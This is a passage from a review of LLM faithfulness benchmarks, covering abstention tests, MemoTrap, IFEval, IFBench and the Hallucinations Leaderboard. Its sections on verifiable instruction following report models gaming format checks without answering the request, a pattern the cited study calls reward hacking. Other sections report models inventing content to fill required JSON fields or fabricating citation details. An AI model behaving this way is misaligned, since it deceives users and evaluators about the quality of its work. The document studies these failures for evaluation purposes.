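| Olmo-3-7B | 37.9 | 12.2 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 32.4 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 67.5 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 66.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.5 | 32.1 | 5.6 | 62.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 78.4 | 17.3 | 8.6 | 74.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.8 | 30.4 | 5.6 | 64.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning | 77.6 | 53.5 | 3.4 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
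| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning | 81.4 | 56.6 | 2.1 | 41.7 | 33.8 |

Over-answering was the more common fault in 34 of the 39 sets of results. Gemma-4-31B is typical, while Olmo-3-7B has the opposite problem and abstains on nearly half of the questions it could have answered.

Of the 39 models, Qwen3.6-27B in reasoning mode gave the most correct answers when the passage was sufficient, and Olmo-3-7B abstained most often when it was insufficient. But each handled only about a third of the pairs correctly.

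Most of this drop would occur even if the two kinds of success were unrelated. In that case, a model's strict accuracy in each subset would be the product of its two separate rates. For Gemma-4-31B, these products average 58.4%, compared with the actual 57.6%, and the other rows in the table are also within about one point. Strict accuracy therefore adds little information to the two separate rates. The pairs are still useful because they ensure that both rates cover the same questions and that a model can't guess from the question alone whether to abstain.

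### Reasoning mode

Reasoning mode raised over-answering in 10 of the 12 Qwen models tested with and without it. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rate rose from 30.4% to 53.5%. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-9B, where it fell from 32.1% to 17.3%, giving that model the highest strict accuracy of all. Each figure is based on 3,344 responses, so differences this large can't be due to chance.

The ten models that over-answered more also over-abstained less. Reasoning seems to have made them more likely to answer, whether or not the passage contained enough information. The prompt told every model to write out its reasoning, so the comparison is between a built-in reasoning mode and ordinary step-by-step writing, not between reasoning and no reasoning.

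Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that models may generally over-answer because of how they are trained. Developers often reward correct answers and treat an abstention like a mistake, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. This explanation is plausible, but the evaluation does not test it, and it does not explain why two models from the same family moved in opposite directions. The study's separate training experiments examine how to change over-answering.

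### Where the unsupported answers come from

Every model showed some leakage, and in most families it increased with size. Family averages ranged from 5.8% for Olmo to 14.7% for Llama. In every family, the leakage rate was well under half the over-answering rate, so most of the unsupported answers did not match the original answer.

Some of the rest may also have drawn on parametric knowledge. One counterfactual passage says that the singer Camila Cabello's native language is Catalan, and the insufficient version leaves that sentence out. Given the insufficient version, Llama-3.3-70B answered "Spanish", reasoning that she was born in Havana. Zhang, Peng and colleagues present this as an example of leakage, but their formula does not count it, because the judge compares the response with "Catalan" and marks it wrong. The leakage rate therefore misses most recall of true facts in the counterfactual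 subset, which lowers the averages.

The formula can also overcount leakage. In the subset with real facts, it would count "Spanish" as leakage, although a model could infer that answer from the passage's mention of Havana. The passage still doesn't support the answer, since a person born in Havana may have another native language, but an answer inferred this way doesn't come purely from memory.

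The two subsets that share questions also allow a newer comparison of true and counterfactual passages. Gemma-4-31B answered 85.5% of the questions correctly with the true passages, but gave the answer in the counterfactual passages only 42.1% of the time. It abstained on 13% of the counterfactual passages and gave some other answer, presumably often the real-world fact, on about 45%. With the true passages, it gave some other answer 6% of the time. No model scored above 55% on the counterfactual passages, so open models released in 2026 still had the problem that NQ-Swap and FaithEval exposed.

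### When the passage is wrong

Some of these "failures" might help the user. Someone who asks which country the United States fought in the First World War, and supplies a web page that says Taiwan, probably wants to know that the page is wrong. Longpre and colleagues made some nonsensical swaps, such as a passage in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter, and acknowledged that a model may have good reason to doubt such a text.

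*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gives a model a true passage, a false one and one that lacks the answer for each of 3,629 questions about news events. The true answer always counts as correct, even when the passage contradicts it. Repeating a false answer from the passage is an error, whereas on NQ-Swap it counts as correct.

They compared two prompts. The first let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to settle conflicts by giving the answer it believed. The second told it to check whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or abstain. On events from before the models' training data ended, o4-mini repeated the false answer 34% of the time with the first prompt and 87% with the second, while GPT-5.1 did so 43% and 75% of the time. On a test like NQ-Swap, both changes would count as large gains in faithfulness.

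The second prompt also made the models abstain when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92% to 63%, almost entirely because it abstained. Asking a model to check a passage is therefore a poor safeguard if the same prompt tells it to answer only from that passage. With a different prompt, which warned that the passage might mislead and told the models to prioritise their own knowledge, they recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers lost under the second prompt.

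These results are a strong argument against treating a high score on false passages as a sign of a better model. They are a weaker argument against measuring faithfulness, because many users need the passage to take priority. Someone who asks about a contract, a novel or a witness statement wants to know what is in it, even if the model has other information. FaithEval and PFaithBench instruct the model to use only the passage, so a model that answers from memory does not follow the instruction, and the user may not notice that the answer came from somewhere else. The objection is stronger against NQ-Swap when the prompt contains only a passage and a question, as it does in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, because such a prompt does not specify whether the passage or the model's memory takes priority.

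A model can correct a false passage only if it learned the correct answer in training. For questions about events after its training data ended, GPT-5.1 repeated 92% of the false answers, even when the prompt let it use its own knowledge. Users are most likely to supply a document when the information is new or private, which is when the model's memory is least likely to help it correct errors.

Besides repeating a passage's error or silently correcting it, a model can give the passage's answer and add that it seems to be wrong. Llama-3.3-70B came close with the counterfactual passage about Cabello. In its written reasoning, it noted that Catalan was an odd native language for someone from Havana, but its final answer was just "Catalan". The tests differ in whether they would accept such a warning in the answer itself. FaithEval's counterfactual part requires only that the response mention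 the expected answer, and PFaithBench's judge allows harmless extra explanation. The exact match score that the Hallucinations Leaderboard uses for short answers would mark the same response wrong.

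## What does MemoTrap show about instructions that conflict with memorised text?

MemoTrap tests conflicts between a model's memory and the user's instruction, rather than between its memory and a passage as in NQ-Swap. Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu created the dataset and entered it in the Inverse Scaling Prize. The prize's version has 936 items. When an item asks the model to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder", the faithful answer is "heavy", even though it misquotes the proverb.

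People find these items easy. *Inverse Scaling*, the report on the contest (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), says that crowdworkers agreed with the label on every item in a random sample of at least 50. With a sample of 50, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 6%, but that is far too low to explain the models' results.

### Scoring without writing

In the prize and on the Hallucinations Leaderboard, as on RACE, the model writes nothing, and the program compares how likely it is to produce each option, here "heavy." and "fonder.". If an ending has several tokens, the program multiplies their probabilities. It then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1:

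p = P(requested ending) / (P(requested ending) + P(memorised ending))

The item counts as right if p is above 0.5, so random guessing scores 50%. The table works through the "heavy" item with invented probabilities for two models.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "heavy." | 0.003 | 0.18 |
| Probability of "fonder." | 0.001 | 0.42 |
| Rescaled probability of "heavy." (p) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
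| Result on MemoTrap | Right | Wrong |

The small model passes and the large model fails, even though sampling would produce "heavy." 0.3% of the time from the small model and 18% of the time from the large one. This happens because p depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two endings, not on how likely the model is to write something else. In this example, scoring text that the models generate would rank the large model higher.

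### The Inverse Scaling Prize results

The contest drew 99 submissions, and MemoTrap was one of 11 winners. McKenzie and colleagues tested the winning tasks on several series of models, each containing models of different sizes:

- GPT-2 and GPT-3 from OpenAI
- OPT from Meta
- Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind
- several series from Anthropic

The largest models took roughly 100,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest. Most were base models, but one OpenAI series and two Anthropic series had further training to make them more helpful. Results for Google's PaLM and for GPT-4 arrived after the contest closed.

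In most model series, accuracy on MemoTrap fell with every increase in scale. The exceptions were OPT and PaLM, where accuracy rose slightly at the largest sizes, but both series started above 50% and ended below it. Other researchers had classified MemoTrap as a task with U-shaped scaling, in which performance falls and then recovers as models grow, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models remained less accurate than the small ones.

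GPT-4 also scored below 50%, and lower than every GPT-3 model. An early version of GPT-4 with further training from human feedback also scored below 50%. McKenzie and colleagues received these results privately and had no other details about either model.

The contest's design could have exaggerated the trend. Entrants had to submit results for GPT-3, so they had a reason to choose items on which larger GPT-3 models did worse. To guard against this, the organisers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants could not use to choose items. The fall in accuracy on those models is better evidence of the trend than the fall on GPT-3.

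When McKenzie and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt for Anthropic's base models, accuracy improved at each model size, but the larger models still did not show their usual advantage over smaller ones.

### The strong-prior explanation

McKenzie and colleagues attribute these results to a "strong prior". Larger models seem to give more weight to their parametric knowledge when it conflicts with the prompt. They also memorise more. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier research in which a tenfold increase in size led models to memorise roughly 19% more of their training data.

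They also tested Anthropic's base models at 15 points during training. On MemoTrap, the accuracy of smaller models tended to rise as training went on, while that of large models rose and then fell. This fits the explanation, since a large model might first learn to use the word in the instruction and later memorise so many proverbs that they override the instruction.

Two other winning tasks produced similar results. In Redefine, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The largest model in every series did worse than the smallest. In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a small mistake such as "prios" for "priors", and larger models more often corrected it. The decline on Resisting Correction was steeper in two of the series with further training, including one that Anthropic had trained with human feedback, so such training does not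 necessarily solve the problem.

Resisting Correction is also closer to ordinary use. Someone might well ask a model to copy a contract clause that departs from the standard wording, whereas few people need a proverb with the wrong ending. None of the winning tasks received the contest's larger prizes, partly because many of them did not show convincingly that failure would matter in the real world.

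McKenzie and colleagues point out that the memorised word in a MemoTrap item can also begin a longer ending that follows the instruction, such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy". Comparing "heavy" with "fonder" would count this ending as a failure. They suggest adding a full stop to both options, so that "fonder" counts only if the sentence ends there. The options in their printed example already have full stops, so it is unclear how many items have this problem.

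### High scores for small models

The same pattern appeared on the Hallucinations Leaderboard. In their blog post, Hong and colleagues reported that BLOOM-560M, a base model with 560 million parameters, was one of the best on MemoTrap and that small models generally did well. In the later paper, GPT-Neo-125M beat the 1.3- and 2.7-billion-parameter versions of GPT-Neo on the instruction-following tasks, which combine MemoTrap and IFEval. Hong and colleagues attribute this mainly to the strong prior.

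A model can do well on MemoTrap by not knowing the proverb, which makes these results odd for a test of faithfulness. A model that has never learned "absence makes the heart grow fonder" has no particular tendency to write "fonder". It may choose "heavy" simply because that word has just appeared in the prompt. This answer agrees with the instruction, so it is faithful by definition, but the item doesn't show what the model would do if it had a conflicting memory to overcome.

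A calculation shows how much this could matter. If a model knows a share k of the proverbs, and its accuracy is f on those and g on the rest, its overall accuracy is kf + (1 − k)g. Suppose a small model knows 20% of the proverbs and a large one knows 90%, and both choose the requested ending 80% of the time when they don't know the proverb. When they know it, the small model chooses the requested ending 40% of the time and the large one 50%.

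- Small model: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72
- Large model: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53

The large model follows the instruction more often when there is a real conflict, yet it scores 19 points lower. A fall in accuracy with size therefore does not by itself show that larger models are worse at following instructions that conflict with their memory.

However, ignorance of the proverbs can't explain GPT-4's result. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of f and g, so if it is below 50%, and the model does no worse than chance on proverbs it doesn't know, f must be below 50%. GPT-4 must therefore have preferred the memorised ending on most of the proverbs it knew, unless many of the items had the problem with longer endings. This makes MemoTrap better evidence of a fault in the large models than of faithfulness in the small ones.

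Small models' high scores on MemoTrap also affect the leaderboard's overall faithfulness score, which averages nine results. A 20-point lead on MemoTrap would add about 2.2 points to that average, as much as the gap between GPT-Neo-125M (32.1) and GPT-Neo-2.7B (34.3). In each model family that Hong and colleagues compared by size, the larger models had the higher faithfulness score, and their lead would probably be wider without MemoTrap.

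Longpre and colleagues avoided the same difficulty on NQ-Swap by counting only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. A MemoTrap evaluation could similarly count only the proverbs that a model completes correctly when the instruction is removed.

### Newer models that write their own endings

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* appears to have tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on MemoTrap items it had memorised, since the model gave the memorised ending for every item when there was no conflicting instruction. The model wrote its own answers, and a program searched the first 256 tokens of each for the two endings. With the conflicting instruction, 66.7% of answers contained only the memorised ending and 30.0% contained only the requested one. The other 3.3% contained both or neither, so nearly all the failures were recitations of the original quote.

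In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) found a much higher rate of success. They tested six instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and four versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They kept 831 items from the public release of MemoTrap that ask for a quote to end in a given word instead of the memorised one. They used 200 of these to tune a method for making models follow prompts more closely, and the other 631 for testing. Without that method, the models gave the requested ending 66.0% of the time on average.

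The choice of items probably explains part of the difference between 30% and 66%. Lee and colleagues did not limit the test to quotes that each model knew, so some of the successes may have involved no conflict with memorised text. The models also differed. Lee and colleagues give only the average for all six. If Llama-3.1-8B had scored 30% in their test too, the other five would have needed to average about 73%, which is possible, so the two results may be consistent.

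Lee and colleagues counted an answer as right if its first complete line ended with the requested word. This rule accepts the longer endings that McKenzie and colleagues worried about, such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy", but rejects a correct quote if the model adds a comment on the same line. The rule in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* would accept the quote with the comment, but would not count the longer ending as a success because it contains both the memorised word, "fonder", and the requested one, "heavy".

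The average of 66% is also much further above chance when the model writes its own answer than it would be on the leaderboard. Guessing between two given endings is right half the time, but a model that writes words at random would almost never produce the requested ending. Neither study reports how the same models score when a program compares the two endings, so the size of the difference between the methods is unknown. The invented example above shows that it could be large, especially for small base models that would rarely write either ending.

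The 2026 results show that the fault persists in instruction-tuned models, but not whether it still grows with model size. Lee and colleagues tested six models across an eightfold range of sizes, but an average of their scores hides any trend. All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so their scores may not apply to those models.

### The effect of longer reasoning

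Models can also use more computation by reasoning for longer before they answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested whether this helps on the prize tasks, using OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt set a budget of reasoning tokens and told the model to use all of it. The format also differed from the earlier ones, because the model saw the options and wrote its choice between answer tags, but didn't have to come up with the ending itself.

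On MemoTrap, o3 and o4-mini became more accurate as they reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate once it used extended reasoning, then stayed about the same however long it reasoned. On Resisting Correction, all three models improved with longer reasoning, and on Redefine, Claude Sonnet 4 improved while the other two stayed fairly stable. It is therefore hard to attribute Claude Sonnet 4's drop on MemoTrap to a general tendency for reasoning to make models favour memorised text. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) concludes that the weaknesses that worsen with longer reasoning differ from those the Inverse Scaling Prize found in larger models.

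## Does IFEval measure faithfulness or only compliance with format?

Most of the instructions in IFEval concern the form of a response, such as its length or punctuation. Unlike the instructions in MemoTrap, they rarely conflict with anything a model has memorised. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wanted to avoid human graders, who are slow and expensive, and LLM judges, which may be biased. They therefore used only instructions that a short program can check and left out requests like "write with a funny tone", which graders can interpret differently.

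### What the program checks

IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction. Some types set the number of words, sentences, paragraphs or sections. Others require or forbid certain keywords, or ban commas. The rest include requirements for a title in double angle brackets, an all-lowercase response or JSON output.

Zhou and colleagues took tasks such as writing an essay and added one to three randomly chosen instructions to each. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

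IFEval produces four scores. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the response follows every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions followed. Each is scored strictly and loosely. For the strict score, a program checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. For the loose score, it also checks the response with the first line, the last line and the asterisks that mark bold or italic text removed, separately and in combination. An instruction then counts as followed if any of the eight versions, including the original, satisfies it.

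Suppose a prompt asks for a letter to a landlord with at least 200 words and no commas, ending with the exact phrase "I look forward to your reply." Two models each write 240 words and end correctly, but both use commas. The first uses them throughout the letter. The second uses only one, in the opening line "Sure, here is your letter:".

| Score | Commas throughout the letter | Comma only in the opening line |
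|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction-level, strict | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Prompt-level, loose | 0 | 1 |
| Instruction-level, loose | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Loose scoring does not penalise a model for a polite introduction, but it can be too generous. Zhou and colleagues warn that removing a line may bring an overlong response under its word limit. The formula also allows different versions of a response to satisfy different instructions. If the second letter had 195 words plus the five in its opening line, it would meet the length requirement only with that line and the comma rule only without it. It would get full loose marks although no single version followed both instructions.

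In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on IFEval's strictest measure, prompt-level strict accuracy, and 85.4% on its most lenient, instruction-level loose accuracy. Both scores come from the same responses, so IFEval scores from different sources are comparable only if they use the same measure.

### Passing with invented content

In one IFEval prompt, the model must name the builder of the first artificial ice rink and give the location and year, in fewer than 487 words. Zhou and colleagues give "John Gamgee", "London, England" and "1876" as an example of a passing response. IFEval's program checks only the word limit, so a made-up builder, city and year would also pass.

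*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example from a model trained to satisfy such checks. The model was asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The prompt also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several keywords, including "interview" at least five times. The model wrote the keywords in bold over and over and did not attempt the calculation. Such a response can meet the length, highlighting and keyword requirements if it is long enough.

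### Is breaking an instruction unfaithful?

IFEval can be counted as a faithfulness test because faithfulness means adhering to the supplied context, which includes instructions. A model that uses commas after being told not to has departed from that context. Hong and colleagues include the test on their leaderboard for much the same reason, that a faithful model should follow the user's instructions. *HAD* also counts such breaches as hallucinations, but lists them separately from contradictions of the input.

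It can also be hard to separate following instructions from being faithful to a document. On FaithEval and PFaithBench, for example, a model that answers from memory also breaks an instruction in the prompt. A few IFEval instructions involve reproducing supplied text. One type requires the model to repeat the user's request word for word before answering, and a model that garbles the request has misrepresented its source in a fairly ordinary sense.

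IFEval arguably doesn't measure faithfulness, because it never compares a response with a source text. A summary could reverse the meaning of an article and still pass if it had the right number of bullet points. The failures that the test does detect often seem to reflect a lack of skill. For example, a model that writes 290 words when asked for 300 has probably miscounted rather than ignored the instruction.

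Results for separate types of instruction support this. Pyatkin and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, before training it specifically on such constraints. It followed 94.2% of IFEval's instructions about visible format, such as titles and bullet points, but only 68.6% of those about length. It scored 7.0% on a harder set of constraints on individual words. Differences in difficulty could easily produce gaps this large, but a general tendency to disregard the user would not.

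In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found something similar within a single type of instruction. They took 48 prompts with a word-count requirement and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, with each of "at least", "at most" and "around", which gave 10,944 prompts for Qwen3-8B. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail, even though the new limit is easier to meet. It is hard to attribute these failures to a weaker tendency to follow the prompt.

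A model can fail IFEval through lack of skill, but the same is true of other faithfulness tests, including RACE, so this objection is not decisive. A more serious problem is that IFEval has no source text. A model that fails has departed from the supplied context, at least by the broad definition, but a pass is no evidence that it would represent a document accurately.

Training a model to follow instructions can make it less faithful, which suggests that the two are separate abilities. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model, first on summarisation and answering questions from passages, and then on general instructions. The second stage raised its instruction-following score, as judged by GPT-4, from 0.30 to 0.74, but lowered its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers, measured with SummaC, from 0.82 to 0.55. Longer responses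 explain only part of this drop, since faithfulness also fell substantially among responses no longer than the reference answers.

Wu and colleagues found the reverse when the training order was switched. Vicuna-7B, which already followed instructions, became more faithful after they trained it on tasks with supplied passages, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. These are small models from 2023, and GPT-4 scored instruction-following on open-ended responses rather than on IFEval's constraints.

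*Context-DPO* (2024) reports that training models to follow passages also made them better at following instructions to answer questions using edited facts in the prompt. That task is close to what the models were trained to do, so the result is little evidence that the training would help them follow format instructions, such as keeping to a word limit or avoiding commas.

### How close models are to the ceiling

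Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5's accuracy on IFEval at 95.9%, after correcting some flawed or ambiguous prompts. LLM Stats, a third-party site that tracks benchmark scores, listed Qwen3.5-27B as the best open model in June 2026, with 95.0%. Pyatkin and colleagues noted that even in 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%, higher than GPT-4's prompt-level scores in 2023.

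A model that scores 95.9% fails about 22 of the 541 prompts. The standard error is about 0.9 points, so the test can't reliably distinguish that score from 95.0%. The original prompts also contained errors, which may have caused a few of the failures on uncorrected versions.

### New constraints

High scores on IFEval could mean that models have learned to follow precise instructions in general, or only that they have practised its 25 types of constraint. To find out, Pyatkin and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI built IFBench, which has 58 new types and 300 prompts. Its tasks come from real conversations between users and chatbots, and people checked that each constraint made sense for its task. One constraint asks for twice as many statements as questions, and another for every Nth word to be in French.

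In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench despite doing well on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they learned its particular constraints without the general skill. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. A model with no special preparation for either test would probably also score lower on IFBench.

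Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained Tülu 3 by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a program confirmed that it had followed a constraint. In one experiment, the training constraints were the same types as in the test but used different numbers. For example, the model practised limits of 20 to 40 sentences and was then tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the test's range. A model that had fully learned the rule would have scored as well after training on either range.

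Training on more of IFEval's own constraint types raised IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench. Developers do train on these types. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, which describes generating training examples from IFEval's list of constraints.

IFBench scores have since risen considerably. In May, Ai2 (2026) published results from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Grok 4.20 scored 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Grok 4.3 now has the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, at 83.3%.

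This leaves IFBench more room than IFEval to distinguish between models. But Ai2 released training constraints and checking programs alongside the test, so some of the improvement may come from practice on similar constraints. The test constraints are also public.

### Reworded prompts

Dong and colleagues' IFEval++ keeps IFEval's constraint types and adds nine variants of each of the 541 original prompts. Three reword the prompt, three add an instruction that the program doesn't check, and three change the constraint or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passes a case only if it passes the original and all nine variants.

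GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%, and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.0% to 22.2%.

These drops look worse than they are, because requiring a model to pass all ten versions lowers any score. If GPT-5 had passed each version 95.9% of the time and its failures had been independent, it would have passed all ten in only 66% of cases (0.959¹⁰). It did better because its failures tended to occur in the same cases.

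GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three reworded versions in 90.4% of cases. The figure was 88.7% when the constraint or task changed, and 86.5% when the prompt contained an extra instruction. Rewording had the smallest effect, which suggests that GPT-5's high IFEval score did not depend much on having memorised the prompts. Still, in about one case in six, it passed the original but failed at least one close variant. A user who relies on a word limit or a required format would notice such failures, even though the model's IFEval score is close to the maximum.

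### Meeting the constraint without answering the request

IFBench uses the same kind of checking program as IFEval, so it also doesn't check how well a response answers the underlying request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the consequences by asking recent models to answer IFBench's requests with and without the constraints. Three LLM judges rated how well each response answered the underlying request, from 1 to 10.

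All the models did well without the constraints. With the constraints, ratings fell, most of all for the models that followed them best. DeepSeek V4 Pro received a rating of 9.33 for its answer to one request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the constraint but received 2.00.

Part of this decline is unavoidable. An explanation in which every Nth word is French will be worse than an ordinary one, so a model that follows such a rule will lose marks it would have kept by ignoring the rule. This doesn't account for the DeepSeek response, since a proper explanation could easily contain five numbers.

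Training results also suggest that the need to satisfy constraints does not fully explain the loss of quality. Yoon and colleagues trained small models in five set-ups, using the checking program's result as the reward. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the average rating of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96. On prompts where the original model had already followed the constraints, and training therefore could not improve compliance, the trained model's answers were still rated 1.26 points lower.

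Some newer tests grade the content of a response as well as its form. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asks models to draft a document from an outline, with requirements that apply to particular sections. A prompt might ask for a section in German that traces the origins of the ice hockey world championships. Programs check the formal requirements, and an LLM judge checks whether the section covers the requested content. A well-formatted document with no substantive content scores close to zero.

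GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on these outlined documents. No model exceeded 0.85 when there was no outline and every requirement applied to the whole text. Those lower scores are hard to interpret because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, both scored 0.71. The judge was also only moderately accurate, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotations.

*ComplexIF* (2026) tests models in multi-turn conversations and reports separate results for format constraints, which a program checks, and instructions about meaning, which an LLM judge checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on format and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on meaning. This is consistent with the low ranking of Claude models on IFBench and is another reason not to treat a format score as a measure of instruction following as a whole.

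Neither LIFT nor the meaning-based part of ComplexIF mainly tests faithfulness to a document. A judge can confirm that a section covers the origins of a tournament without checking whether the dates are right or come from a supplied source.

### Testing format and grounding together

Filling in a form from a document requires the right format and values that the source supports. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tests both by asking models to extract information into JSON. Nearly all the models produced valid JSON, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right when the source was text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. These results show that a model can get the format right far more often than the content, but they are not hallucination rates, because a wrong value may be a misreading rather than an invention.

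In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what happens when the source lacks information that the answer format requires. In one set of items, models saw a social media post with counts of its likes and replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to say how people had reacted. For the same input and question, models answered in ordinary prose, in JSON with an option to report insufficient evidence, or in JSON that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a representative reaction.

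The table shows how often five of the 13 models invented a reaction, as percentages of about 40 trials in most cases.

| Model | Prose | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 almost always admitted in prose that it had no replies to judge by, but it invented a reaction every time the form required one. Telling it not to infer sentiment made no difference with that form, although Usman tested this in only ten trials. Haiku invented no reactions because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose.

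IFEval's check for JSON would reverse this result, giving the higher score on these items to the model that was less faithful to the source. It would pass GPT-5.5's 40 invented answers, as long as the JSON was valid, and fail Haiku's 40 refusals.

Usman's required form is an extreme case because it leaves no honest way to comply, so whoever designed the form is partly to blame. GPT-5.5 responded correctly when the form had an option for missing evidence, so its fault was easy to prevent, but all nine open models mostly invented answers even with that option. Usman also tested customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. When the form required a customer's mood, GPT-5.5 again invented one in all 20 trials, while the three Claude models invented nothing. With a transcript, all four models filled in the form correctly every time, so the refusals were a response to the missing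 evidence.

The study is small and was done by one independent researcher, but GPT-5.5's change from 2% to 100% is too large to be due to chance. The study also shows a problem with treating instructions and documents as one supplied context. When the form requires an answer that the document doesn't contain, a model must depart from one of them, and the broad definition of faithfulness doesn't determine which should take priority.

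A similar conflict can arise without a document. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) asked models for references to journal articles only. Models without a reasoning mode often broke the rule by citing real conference papers. Models with reasoning more often presented a conference paper as a journal article and invented the volume and page numbers. This is a failure of factuality, but the reference would pass a simple check on the type of publication listed.

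A test can prevent compliance from hiding invented content by giving no credit to work that the source doesn't support. Artificial Analysis describes a test of this kind with 120 legal tasks, in which three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria. The test also checks the work against the source documents, and a material hallucination reduces the score to zero even if the work meets every criterion.

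## Do the tests rank models in the same order?

The six tests mostly rank models differently in the 2024 results from the Hallucinations Leaderboard, which appear to be the only published results covering all six. No study appears to have run more than two of the tests on models from 2025 or later. For example, *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) measures faithfulness only on XSum and CNN/DailyMail.

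### The leaderboard's results test by test

Hong and colleagues report scores for their 20 models on every test. The table shows six of the models, with scores as percentages. The number in each name is the model's size in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters.

| Model | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | RACE | SQuAD 2.0 | MemoTrap | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 12 | 15 | 28 | 5 | 76 | 13 |
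| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 2 | 23 | 35 | 18 | 52 | 19 |
| Falcon-7B | 4 | 7 | 37 | 26 | 39 | 12 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 6 | 0 | 42 | 1 | 44 | 31 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 17 | 14 | 46 | 34 | 41 | 31 |
| Orca-2-13B | 21 | 1 | 46 | 0 | 43 | 26 |

Orca-2-13B beats GPT-Neo-2.7B by 19 points on XSum but loses to it by 22 on CNN/DailyMail, although both tests involve summarising news articles. Orca-2-13B also shares the top score on RACE but has the lowest on SQuAD 2.0, where Falcon-7B beats it by 26 points. GPT-Neo-125M has the best MemoTrap score of all 20 models and the worst RACE score, three points above guessing. Llama-2-13B-chat scores 35 points lower than GPT-Neo-125M on MemoTrap but 18 points higher on IFEval.

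The leaderboard's earlier blog post covered a different selection of models but showed a similar pattern. Hong and colleagues named GPT-JT among the best on CNN/DailyMail, mGPT as the best on unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, BLOOM-560M among the best on MemoTrap, and Llama-2-13B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct as the best on IFEval.

Some of the reversals probably come from failed output rather than unfaithful output. Orca's CNN/DailyMail summaries have a ROUGE-L of 1, which means they shared almost no words with the references. Copying the first three sentences of a CNN article scores 26, so even a poor summary should score far higher. Empty or cut-off answers are a more likely cause of Orca's score.

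The SQuAD 2.0 scores are also suspiciously low. The best of the 20 models scored 34%, but a model that always returned an empty answer would score about 50%. This fits the mismatch in EleutherAI's test program, where the worked examples and the scoring script use different conventions for how a model should abstain.

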